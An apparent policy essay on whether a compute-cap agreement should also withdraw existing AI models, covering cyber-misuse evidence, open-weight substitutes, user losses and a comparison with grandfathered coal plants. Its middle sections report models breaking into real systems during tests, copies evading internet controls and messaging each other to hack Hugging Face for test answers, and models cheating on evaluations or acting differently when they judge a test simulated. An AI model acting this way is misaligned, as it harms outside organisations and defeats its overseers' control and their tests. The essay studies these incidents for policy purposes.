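MIRI's draft leaves old models in service partly because it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 would speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The models in service in December 2026 are considerably stronger, so that judgement needs rechecking. It was also narrow, because Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement mainly to prevent AI from permanently taking control away from people. They also name cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance among the risks of advanced AI, but think humanity could probably survive those. A government might want to withdraw a model over a danger much smaller than permanent loss of control.

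A case for withdrawing a model has to pass three tests:

- How much harm does the model make possible?
- How much of that harm would remain possible with the models left available, including open-weight models and new ones trained below the cap?
- Would withdrawal itself do harm, for example by taking a tool away from the people who defend computer networks?

A model can easily pass the first test and fail the second, because withdrawing a dangerous model does little good if anyone can download another that is just as dangerous.

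The answers also depend on how the harm comes about. People can misuse a model, a model can do damage that nobody asked for, and developers can use a model to build a stronger one. A training cap does nothing to stop people from misusing existing models, but it does much to prevent developers from building stronger ones.

### Misuse by attackers

The fullest evidence from 2026 concerns computer intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get through a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two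 OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

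The result overstates what a member of the public could do with these models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network was also easier to attack than a real one in several ways, as it had no human defenders, a Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software and a human steering the model could each improve the results.

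Real attackers have so far done less impressive things. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI has made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools were noisy and so easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

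Early in November, British officials also said that software companies were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This is only partly reassuring, because the head of the NCSC warned at the same time that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was a real prospect in the coming months.

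The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which followed in December, has a more urgent tone and warns that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The case for withdrawal on cyber grounds therefore rests more on what attackers could do with the newest models than on what they have done with AI so far.

Biological weapons could justify withdrawal at a much lower probability of misuse, since a single attack could kill many people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing from November 2023, found that models outperform PhD-level experts on its chemistry and biology questions. But making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a good score on questions doesn't show how much a model helps with these. A government that wanted to withdraw a model on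 this ground would need to test whether the model helps untrained people do the practical work.

### What attackers would still have

If a government withdrew the closed models, attackers would still have the open-weight ones. AISI compared the two groups on hacking tasks in the summer of 2026. The strongest open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 (June 2026), did about as well on narrow tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On the longer network simulations, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Open-weight models were therefore four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder notes, and users can easily bypass their safeguards because no company controls access.

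Attackers already rely on such models. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. Withdrawing those closed models would stop the resellers from selling access to them, but their customers could switch to open-weight models. Many of the attacks would probably still succeed, because they have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses.

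Withdrawal would do more against attacks that only the newest closed models can carry out. Even a lag of a few months can matter. In August 2026, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 and Astra had not yet been released. GPT-5.6 failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra always succeeded. Open-weight developers also still trail the leaders. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

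The lag might also last longer under a cap. Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier by training new models, but a cap would limit how large those could be, so developers would have to catch up through better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. If that continued, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would need between five and six years to match Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, it would need about a year and a half. Withdrawing the strongest closed models would therefore keep their abilities from attackers for longer under a low cap than under a high one, though attackers could still use the open-weight models already in circulation.

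Withdrawal could also make some misuse harder to stop. A company that serves a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and cut off the customer, but it can't do this once the customer has moved to a downloaded model. This is an argument for restricting use, with strict safeguards and checks on customers' identities, rather than withdrawing the model. However, Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still relatively easy to get frontier models to produce what their developers had tried to prevent. A government would have to compare the misuse that gets past a company's safeguards with the misuse that nobody would monitor if users moved to downloaded models.

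### Damage that nobody asked for

A model can also cause harm when its user has no bad intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside company. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then searched some 481 million from a wider range of sources and found no other case as serious.

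Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After more experiments, it concluded that the models had explained away good evidence to the contrary and had acted recklessly. It was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which planted malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used what it had obtained to enter a security company's database. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

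The misconduct was limited in that the models stuck to the exercise, did not coordinate with other copies and did not try to hide what they had done. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products. Anthropic found in its own tests that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

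The configuration mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. That test also ran without the usual safeguards.

Taking the Claude models off the market would not have prevented the harm, because it occurred in testing. One of the four models in Anthropic's assessment was an internal research model and another was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Only a rule that also covered internal use could have stopped those tests. Anthropic believes that isolating the test systems from the internet, as it had intended, would have prevented the harm.

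Anthropic's later experiments support replacing one model with another. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. But if the difference is real, a government would have a reason to retire Mythos 5 and keep its successor. Anthropic suspects that some of the improvement comes from additional training in how to behave, which is a reason for a cap to allow some post-training.

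### The model that OpenAI shut down

OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, and this one ended in a withdrawal. While the company was running hacking tests with reduced safeguards, many copies of its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and passed information to one another through an unintended channel. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

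OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Many of the copies had been stuck on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These problems made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the copies discussed with one another.

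Some of the behaviour began earlier, in training. In May, copies left messages for one another and gained access to the internet. A training cap would reduce this part of the danger if it prevented such runs, but it would not affect the tests OpenAI was running on finished models in July.

An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened, and by 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and inference on the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

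OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later spoke to journalists at the US Congress. *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) reproduces one reporter's notes, which state that the "rogue model has been deactivated permanently". OpenAI (2026) was more precise in writing, saying on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. In its technical report, OpenAI describes moving the saved versions to restricted storage and removing the copies from their original locations. None of these steps destroys the weights, so OpenAI has withdrawn the model without deleting it and could restore it later.

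OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 on sale, and its own tests offer some support for that decision. In those tests, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The tests are weaker evidence than an outside assessment because OpenAI designed and ran them itself, after the event. Still, such a large difference suggests that how a model is run can matter more than which model it is.

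Two members of the US House of Representatives responded to the incident with the AI Kill Switch Act. According to thezvi, the bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or cut off its customers, on request or in a crisis. This would make emergency withdrawal possible without anyone having to decide in advance which models to withdraw. The bill would exempt open-weight models, which nobody can switch off centrally.

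### Using old models to build stronger ones

MIRI's judgement was about a model that speeds up AI research. A training cap would forbid the most direct use of such a model, which is to help train a larger successor, but its owner could still use it to look for better training methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, and enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Under their draft, a company could run an old model for its customers but could not use it to develop better algorithms.

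Withdrawing models would stop this research more reliably than asking inspectors to work out what a running model is doing. If existing models can do the research, that reliability is the strongest argument for adding withdrawal to a training cap.

The evidence on AI models' ability to automate AI research is indirect. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for that automation ranged from 2028 to 2033. Zero Energy has since shown that a model can do original work in computer security for most of two days without help. Machine-learning research is a different field, but it also consists largely of forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. MIRI's reassurance from August 2025 is therefore hard to extend to GPT-6.2 Astra without new tests, although Zero Energy doesn't measure how much that model would speed up AI research. The reassurance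 holds up better for GPT-4, which MIRI was considering at the time. GPT-4 itself has not become more capable since then, though better tools may add to what it can do.

Some of the gravest recent warnings concern models that do not exist yet. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he based this on how fast models were improving. A training cap would address that risk better than withdrawal if it came in time, but the period he described begins in March 2027. If developers trained such models before a cap took effect, they would count as existing models, and a cap without a power of withdrawal would leave them in service.

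### Testing models instead of counting compute

Governments can test existing models directly, and the incidents of 2026 show that training compute is a poor guide to which of them are dangerous. OpenAI describes the research model behind the Hugging Face incident as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol". If scale means training compute, a threshold would treat the two models alike, although OpenAI shut down the research model and kept selling Sol. The research model differed in its post-training, which was meant to make it more persistent and better at working with other copies of itself.

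A compute threshold could also miss the models that cause the most concern. Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP. If that applies to Mythos 5, withdrawing only models trained above that level would leave it in service. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover Mythos 5, but it would also cover DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Direct tests also have weaknesses. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's, and AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also behave differently if it concludes that the test is a simulation. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a failure still gives the authorities a specific reason to act. Running the models is cheap, at $168 for a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, but building a realistic test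 takes far more work.

Compute could still help a government decide which models to test first. The tests would have to cover each model with and without its safeguards, because someone who stole the weights would not keep the safeguards. They would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, since the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never on the market.

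## What would be lost if the strongest models were withdrawn?

Even a dangerous model may be worth keeping if withdrawing it would do more harm than good. Some of that harm is easy to measure by comparing the model's test scores and prices with those of the best substitute that would remain legal. It is much harder to estimate how much a company would spend rebuilding its software around another model, or the value of safety research that would never happen.

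### What users and firms would lose

Developers routinely retire models, usually because they have a newer one to offer. A rollback would instead move users to an older or smaller model.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is the best documented. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. OpenAI (2026) explains that these users wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmer style. The company announced a second retirement on 29 January 2026, which took effect on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Developers could still use it through the API.

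The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

People protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 was much stronger on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which the leading models gain about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5, at its high-effort setting, scores 2.65, a gap equal to more than a year and a half of progress.

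*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the protest, found emotional attachment to the model in 27% of them. Other users complained that they had lost, without warning, a way of working they had carefully tuned. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme, one of which covers notice periods, the pace of retirement and whether the replacement was ready. Both studies included only people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how common these losses were among ordinary users.

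A rollback would affect far more people than the retirement of GPT-4o did, because it would remove the model most people were using. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the vast majority of usage had already moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had also spent the preceding months making its newer models warmer and easier to customise. After a rollback, an owner could do something similar for an older model only if the rules allowed enough post-training.

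Something closer to a rollback happened in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, while its older models stayed available. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, had scored Fable 5 at 60 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 56 for the best model still available, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

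The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users then complained that it refused to answer basic biology questions and restricted their coding work. The outage lasted 19 days, which was short enough for many customers to wait it out, so it is weak evidence of what would be lost in a permanent withdrawal.

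Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of GPT-4o's second retirement and about three months' notice for GPT-5. It also lets business customers temporarily switch older models back on while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A treaty would probably be public long before it took effect, so it could give customers more warning than any of these.

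There is little evidence on how difficult it is to move programs to another model. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran the same podcast-processing program on Claude Opus 5.5 and on Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Both finished in about 3.7 minutes. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, against $1.04 for Opus, but it produced 20 verified links instead of 32, followed the format less closely and included a personal topic without asking. One programmer could spot these differences in an afternoon, but a bank or hospital with hundreds of such programs would have to check every one before trusting the new model.

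### How far would quality fall?

The loss would depend heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published scores out of 100 for Ergo and for the current and previous generations of closed models.

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 (current) | GPT-6 Astra (current) | Ergo (open weights) | GPT-5.5 (previous) | Claude Opus 4.8 (previous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark | 71.3 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
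| AutomationBench-AA, tasks in business software | 69.5 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 47.3 | 45.6 |
| Amazon's own engineering tasks, kept out of training | 85.3 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific research tasks | 61.2 | 67.9 | 21.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

An OpenAI customer who went back one generation would hardly notice a difference on DeepSWE but would lose almost everything on the scientific tasks. Amazon ran most of these tests itself and wants people to use Ergo, but it also included two tests on which Ergo does badly, which is hard to explain as marketing. On the tasks Amazon kept out of training, which it considers the most objective measure, the score falls by more than half from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8.

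Ergo beats both previous-generation models on every test in the table, so customers who lost the newest closed models might do better to switch to Ergo, an open-weight model, than to go back to an older closed one. But a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP might well cover Ergo too. If the rules banned its use, law-abiding firms would have to use a weaker model, even though other people could still download Ergo.

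The substitutes are much cheaper. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, at a cost of $3.76 per task. A day later it scored the open-weight GLM-5.3 at 60, at $0.68 per task. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* shows a larger price difference between two models from a single company. Muse Wonder scores 44 at $6.95 per task, and Muse Ember scores 36 at $0.14, about a fiftieth of the price. The six-point gap in September can't be compared with the eight-point gap in November because the two pairs come from different versions of the index. Fable 5.1 scores only 50 on a revised version.

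A low price makes up for lower quality when the work is routine and someone can check the result, but it is little help to a laboratory whose research task the cheaper model can't do. The financial cost of a rollback would therefore fall mainly on a minority of users with demanding tasks, and most of that cost doesn't show up in an average score.

### Fixing software flaws

Some of those demanding users defend computer networks. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*).

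Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, however. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. In the ledger, 217 flaws were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. If repair is the bottleneck, defenders could go some months without their best tool for finding flaws and still have plenty to fix.

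That would be less comforting if the strongest models also write the repairs, since the gap on Amazon's engineering tasks suggests that older models would write worse ones. Attackers would meanwhile keep searching for vulnerabilities with open-weight models. Older models can do some of the defensive work. Anthropic said in June that other public models could find the minor vulnerabilities that had apparently prompted the government's order. These figures aren't enough to estimate how many intrusions a rollback would cause or prevent. But a government worried about defence could restrict the strongest models to vetted security teams instead of withdrawing them.

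### Older models and safety research

An older model can have faults that its successor lacks. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering its users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its removal. On that view, the model's faults partly caused the protest of August 2025.

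Safeguards can also improve from one model to the next. Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model deployed before it. The June order thus moved customers to a model that was easier to misuse but could do less harm if misused. It is hard to say which effect was larger. A rule based on size alone could also remove a better-behaved successor and leave its predecessor in service, which would be a poor trade in a case like Mythos 5 and the newer Claude models.

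Withdrawal could also stop researchers from studying the models that most need study. The June order, for example, applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not have later replayed the Mythos 5 incident if it had deleted the weights. Storing the weights would keep such research possible if the rules let researchers run them. Small models are only a partial replacement, because some of the behaviour researchers want to study may appear only in more capable ones.

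### Chips and lost revenue

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Little of the hardware would become useless in a rollback, because a chip that runs a banned model can also run a permitted one.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies slow down by moving chips from research to other work. In their illustration, research that makes models more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Customers of the permitted models might not want that much extra capacity, which would leave chips idle. But the training cap would free most of the research chips whether or not anyone withdrew a model, so a government should not count those chips as a loss from rollback.

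The owner would mainly lose the higher price it can charge for a leading model. Anthropic's page on Fable 5.2 lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. Bien gives list prices of $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, and $1 and $3 for Ergo. A developer whose customers moved from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would receive half as much revenue unless they used the model more. Smaller models usually need less computing power, so profit might fall by less than revenue.

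This advantage doesn't normally last long. GPT-5.1 came out after August 2025, and OpenAI had retired it from ChatGPT by 11 March 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. An estimate of lost revenue that assumed years of sales at today's prices would therefore be too high, unless the cap itself kept competitors from catching up. Whether the owner could be compensated for any lost revenue is a separate legal question.

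### How long would a rollback last?

The losses would shrink as developers found ways to train better models under the cap. Suppose that a government withdraws models trained with 10^26 FLOP and leaves those at 10^25 in service, a tenfold rollback. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match the withdrawn models after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, years.

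Newer estimates of the rate are mostly higher.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to regain a tenfold rollback |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.3 to 1.3 years |
| Trend cited by Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (80% range 2 to 50) | 1 year (3.3 years to 7 months) |
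| MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16- to 60-fold | 10 to 7 months |

The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from a 2024 study. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly later models match an earlier one using less compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive the result. The objection is fair if the result is used to measure progress in general, but a compute cap removes the models that used a great deal of compute, including wasteful ones that rivals could replace quickly.

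Ho and colleagues estimate that a tenfold cut in compute with the same methods lowers a model's score on their scale by about 0.39 units, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier. By their conversion from scores to the length of software tasks, a model that could handle eight-hour tasks would then handle only two-hour ones. Better methods add about 0.3 units a year at a fixed level of compute, so recovering the loss would take about 15 months. They warn that their estimates are highly uncertain, mainly because the estimates rest on three families of models.

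A cap might slow this recovery. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and found that the most important advance, the transformer architecture, saves more compute in larger models. The transformer's predecessor needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from building bigger models, which a cap would stop.

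Gundlach and colleagues can account for less than a hundredfold efficiency gain at small scales between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a tenfold rollback would take at least five and a half years to make up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale at 2.6-fold over the whole period. At that rate, making up the rollback would take about 26 years.

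The 26-year figure is an extreme case. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters (weights), far smaller than anything a cap would affect, and mostly excluded gains from better training data and post-training. In its review, Epoch AI attributes a large share of recent progress to data and notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But some of that data comes from larger models. In one early case, distillation kept 97% of a model's ability for 3% of its training compute. If a rollback withdrew the larger models, developers would lose the best models for generating data and distillation, and might recover more slowly than the table indicates.

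Limits on research would have a stronger effect. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on better algorithms. If that succeeded completely, r would be 1 and the withdrawn ability would not come back. If it succeeded only partly and r were 1.5 a year, a tenfold rollback would last 5.7 years.

At the threefold rate, the shortfall falls to about 3.3-fold after a year and almost disappears after two. Customers regain their quality of service at the same pace as attackers regain what they lost. Migration expenses and lost revenue come earlier, in the first months. A short rollback is therefore easier to justify when a government has a use for the time, such as working through the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

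When the ability returns, it will take a tenth of the compute, so more people will be able to afford it. Governments might then have to lower the cap, as *The Closing Window* (2026) and Miotti argue. Each reduction would prolong the protection and make customers wait longer for the quality they had lost.

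## Do exempted models stay in use longer and keep improving?

AI models exempted from a compute cap may stay in use longer than the government expects, even though developers now replace their models fairly quickly. In the 1970s, American legislators set strict pollution rules for new power plants and exempted the ones already running, which they expected owners to replace before long. Many of the exempt plants were still in use four decades later. Economists have studied why in detail, and their work gives some idea of how an exemption for AI models might turn out.

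### The exemption for old power plants

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 limited the sulphur dioxide that large new coal boilers could emit. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and for existing plants that undergo a major modification. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) explains that the 1977 rules effectively required new boilers to have a scrubber, which removes sulphur from the exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run. Between 2002 and 2014, the permit for a new coal boiler took 16 months on average. Federal law required neither a scrubber nor a permit for existing boilers that had not undergone a major modification.

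More than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, although legislators had expected the old plants to close after about 30 years. Some owners spent heavily to keep them running. By the late 1980s, several of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

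Congress had sensible reasons for the exemption. Hsu (2006) reports arguments from the time that sudden changes frustrate owners who invested under the old rules and discourage future investment, and that pollution controls are much cheaper to install during construction than afterwards. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) adds the political explanation that owners of existing plants, unlike the future owners of unbuilt ones, can organise against a rule. Existing firms may even favour strict standards for new plants, because such standards keep competitors out.

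The arguments about investment and politics also apply to AI. Companies trained their models lawfully, and customers built software on them. The United States and China would probably sign a cap more readily if they could keep their existing models. The argument about cost is even stronger for models, because no owner can refit a finished model to comply, however much they spend.

### Why exempt plants last longer

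Stavins explains the effect with a simple model of investment. A machine costs M to buy and earns net revenue NR each year, before maintenance. The maintenance cost C(t) rises as the machine ages. At an interest rate r, a firm will buy the machine and run it for T years if

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

In a competitive industry, firms keep buying machines until the two sides are equal. They run each machine until its maintenance cost equals its revenue, when C(T) = NR.

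A strict rule for new machines raises M, so firms buy fewer of them. Output becomes scarcer, and its price rises until NR is high enough to justify buying new machines again. The higher revenue also makes it worthwhile to keep repairing old machines, so T rises too.

The exemption is also worth money. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, treats it as an asset that the owner loses by scrapping the plant. Tighter rules for new plants make the exemption more valuable, which gives the owner another reason to delay scrapping the old one.

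Exempt plants may also run for more hours. Scrubbers are expensive to operate, so a new plant could cost more to run than an old one. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Stanton, which found that utilities cut output from their newer, cleaner units and used the older ones more.

### How large is the effect?

According to Stavins, Gruenspecht (1982) made an early estimate of the effects of stricter 1981 emission standards for new cars, using measurements of how car sales and scrapping respond to prices. The standards reduced new-car sales by 2% to 5% over five years, and people kept their older, dirtier cars for longer. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years and hydrocarbons by up to 2%, while nitrogen oxides fell throughout. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbons were 15% lower. These increases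 were brief because drivers replace cars fairly quickly. Stavins expects the problem to be worse for assets that last for decades, such as power plants.

Most studies of power plants found that the rules delayed replacement, but their findings differ on whether the rules increased pollution. Maloney and Brady (1988) found less investment in new plants where air regulation was stricter, and concluded that the delay had harmed the environment. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that regulation raised the age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Both studies measured strictness by how much a state's air-quality agency spent, which is a rough guide to what the rules required of a particular plant.

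Heutel's model helps to explain how plants could get older without pollution getting worse. He fitted it to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, then simulated different policies. When he made the rules for new boilers 10% stricter, owners scrapped fewer old ones. Emissions were still 10% lower after ten years, because the new boilers that utilities no longer built were mostly coal-fired. When he ended the exemption altogether, which had covered 87% of boilers at the start, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and emissions after ten years were 60% lower than with the exemption.

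The final version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how long exempt boilers last. It compares exempt boilers with regulated ones, taking account of state sulphur rules that earlier work had left out. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant, the average remaining life would rise from 25 years to more than 60. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

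The cost to society is much less certain. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, whereas the 2022 draft estimated it at up to $65 billion.

The effect on how long plants stay open also appears outside the United States. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, 2019) covers coal-fired units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. Bialek and colleagues report its finding that plants retired significantly later where the rules for old and new plants differed more.

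But an exemption does not always prolong an asset's life. Levinson (1999) found no significant relationship between exemptions and the age of facilities in commercial printing and paint manufacturing. Market conditions can also matter more than regulation. Linn and McCormack (2019, *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*) modelled the eastern US power grid and attributed nearly all coal retirements between 2005 and 2015 to natural gas prices and electricity consumption. Old coal plants that had run for decades under a favourable exemption could still close once a competitor became cheap enough.

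### The dispute over "major modification"

An existing plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a major modification that increases emissions. The owner may then have to install a scrubber, which is very expensive. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement do not count as major modifications, but the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) describes the scope of the maintenance exemption as "in considerable dispute".

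Owners could keep a plant running almost indefinitely by replacing one part at a time and calling each replacement maintenance. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began a series of cases against utilities it accused of doing this. According to Rabinowitsh, the Supreme Court later closed part of the loophole in the case against Duke by making it harder for plants to avoid review if they significantly increased their annual emissions.

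In 2003 the EPA also tried a numerical limit, letting owners replace components with equivalent new ones as long as the cost stayed below about a fifth of the value of the whole unit (Parker, *Clean Air and New Source Review*, 2005). The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in 2006. In July 2026 the same court was still hearing disputes about modifications and upheld another EPA rule on when they trigger review (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*).

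A stricter definition has drawbacks too. Stavins points out that making a plant more efficient can trigger review, because an efficient plant is likely to run more, so owners may avoid improvements that would reduce pollution overall. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, by Bushnell and Wolfram, found that stricter enforcement reduced investment in the plants most at risk of losing their exemption. But stricter enforcement had no discernible effect on emissions, so the harm may have been small.

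Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exempting old plants from new standards gives owners a reason to keep them running, and a stronger reason if owners may modernise the plants without meeting those standards. They accept that looser rules on modernising encourage some useful upgrades, but say these rules also discourage others.

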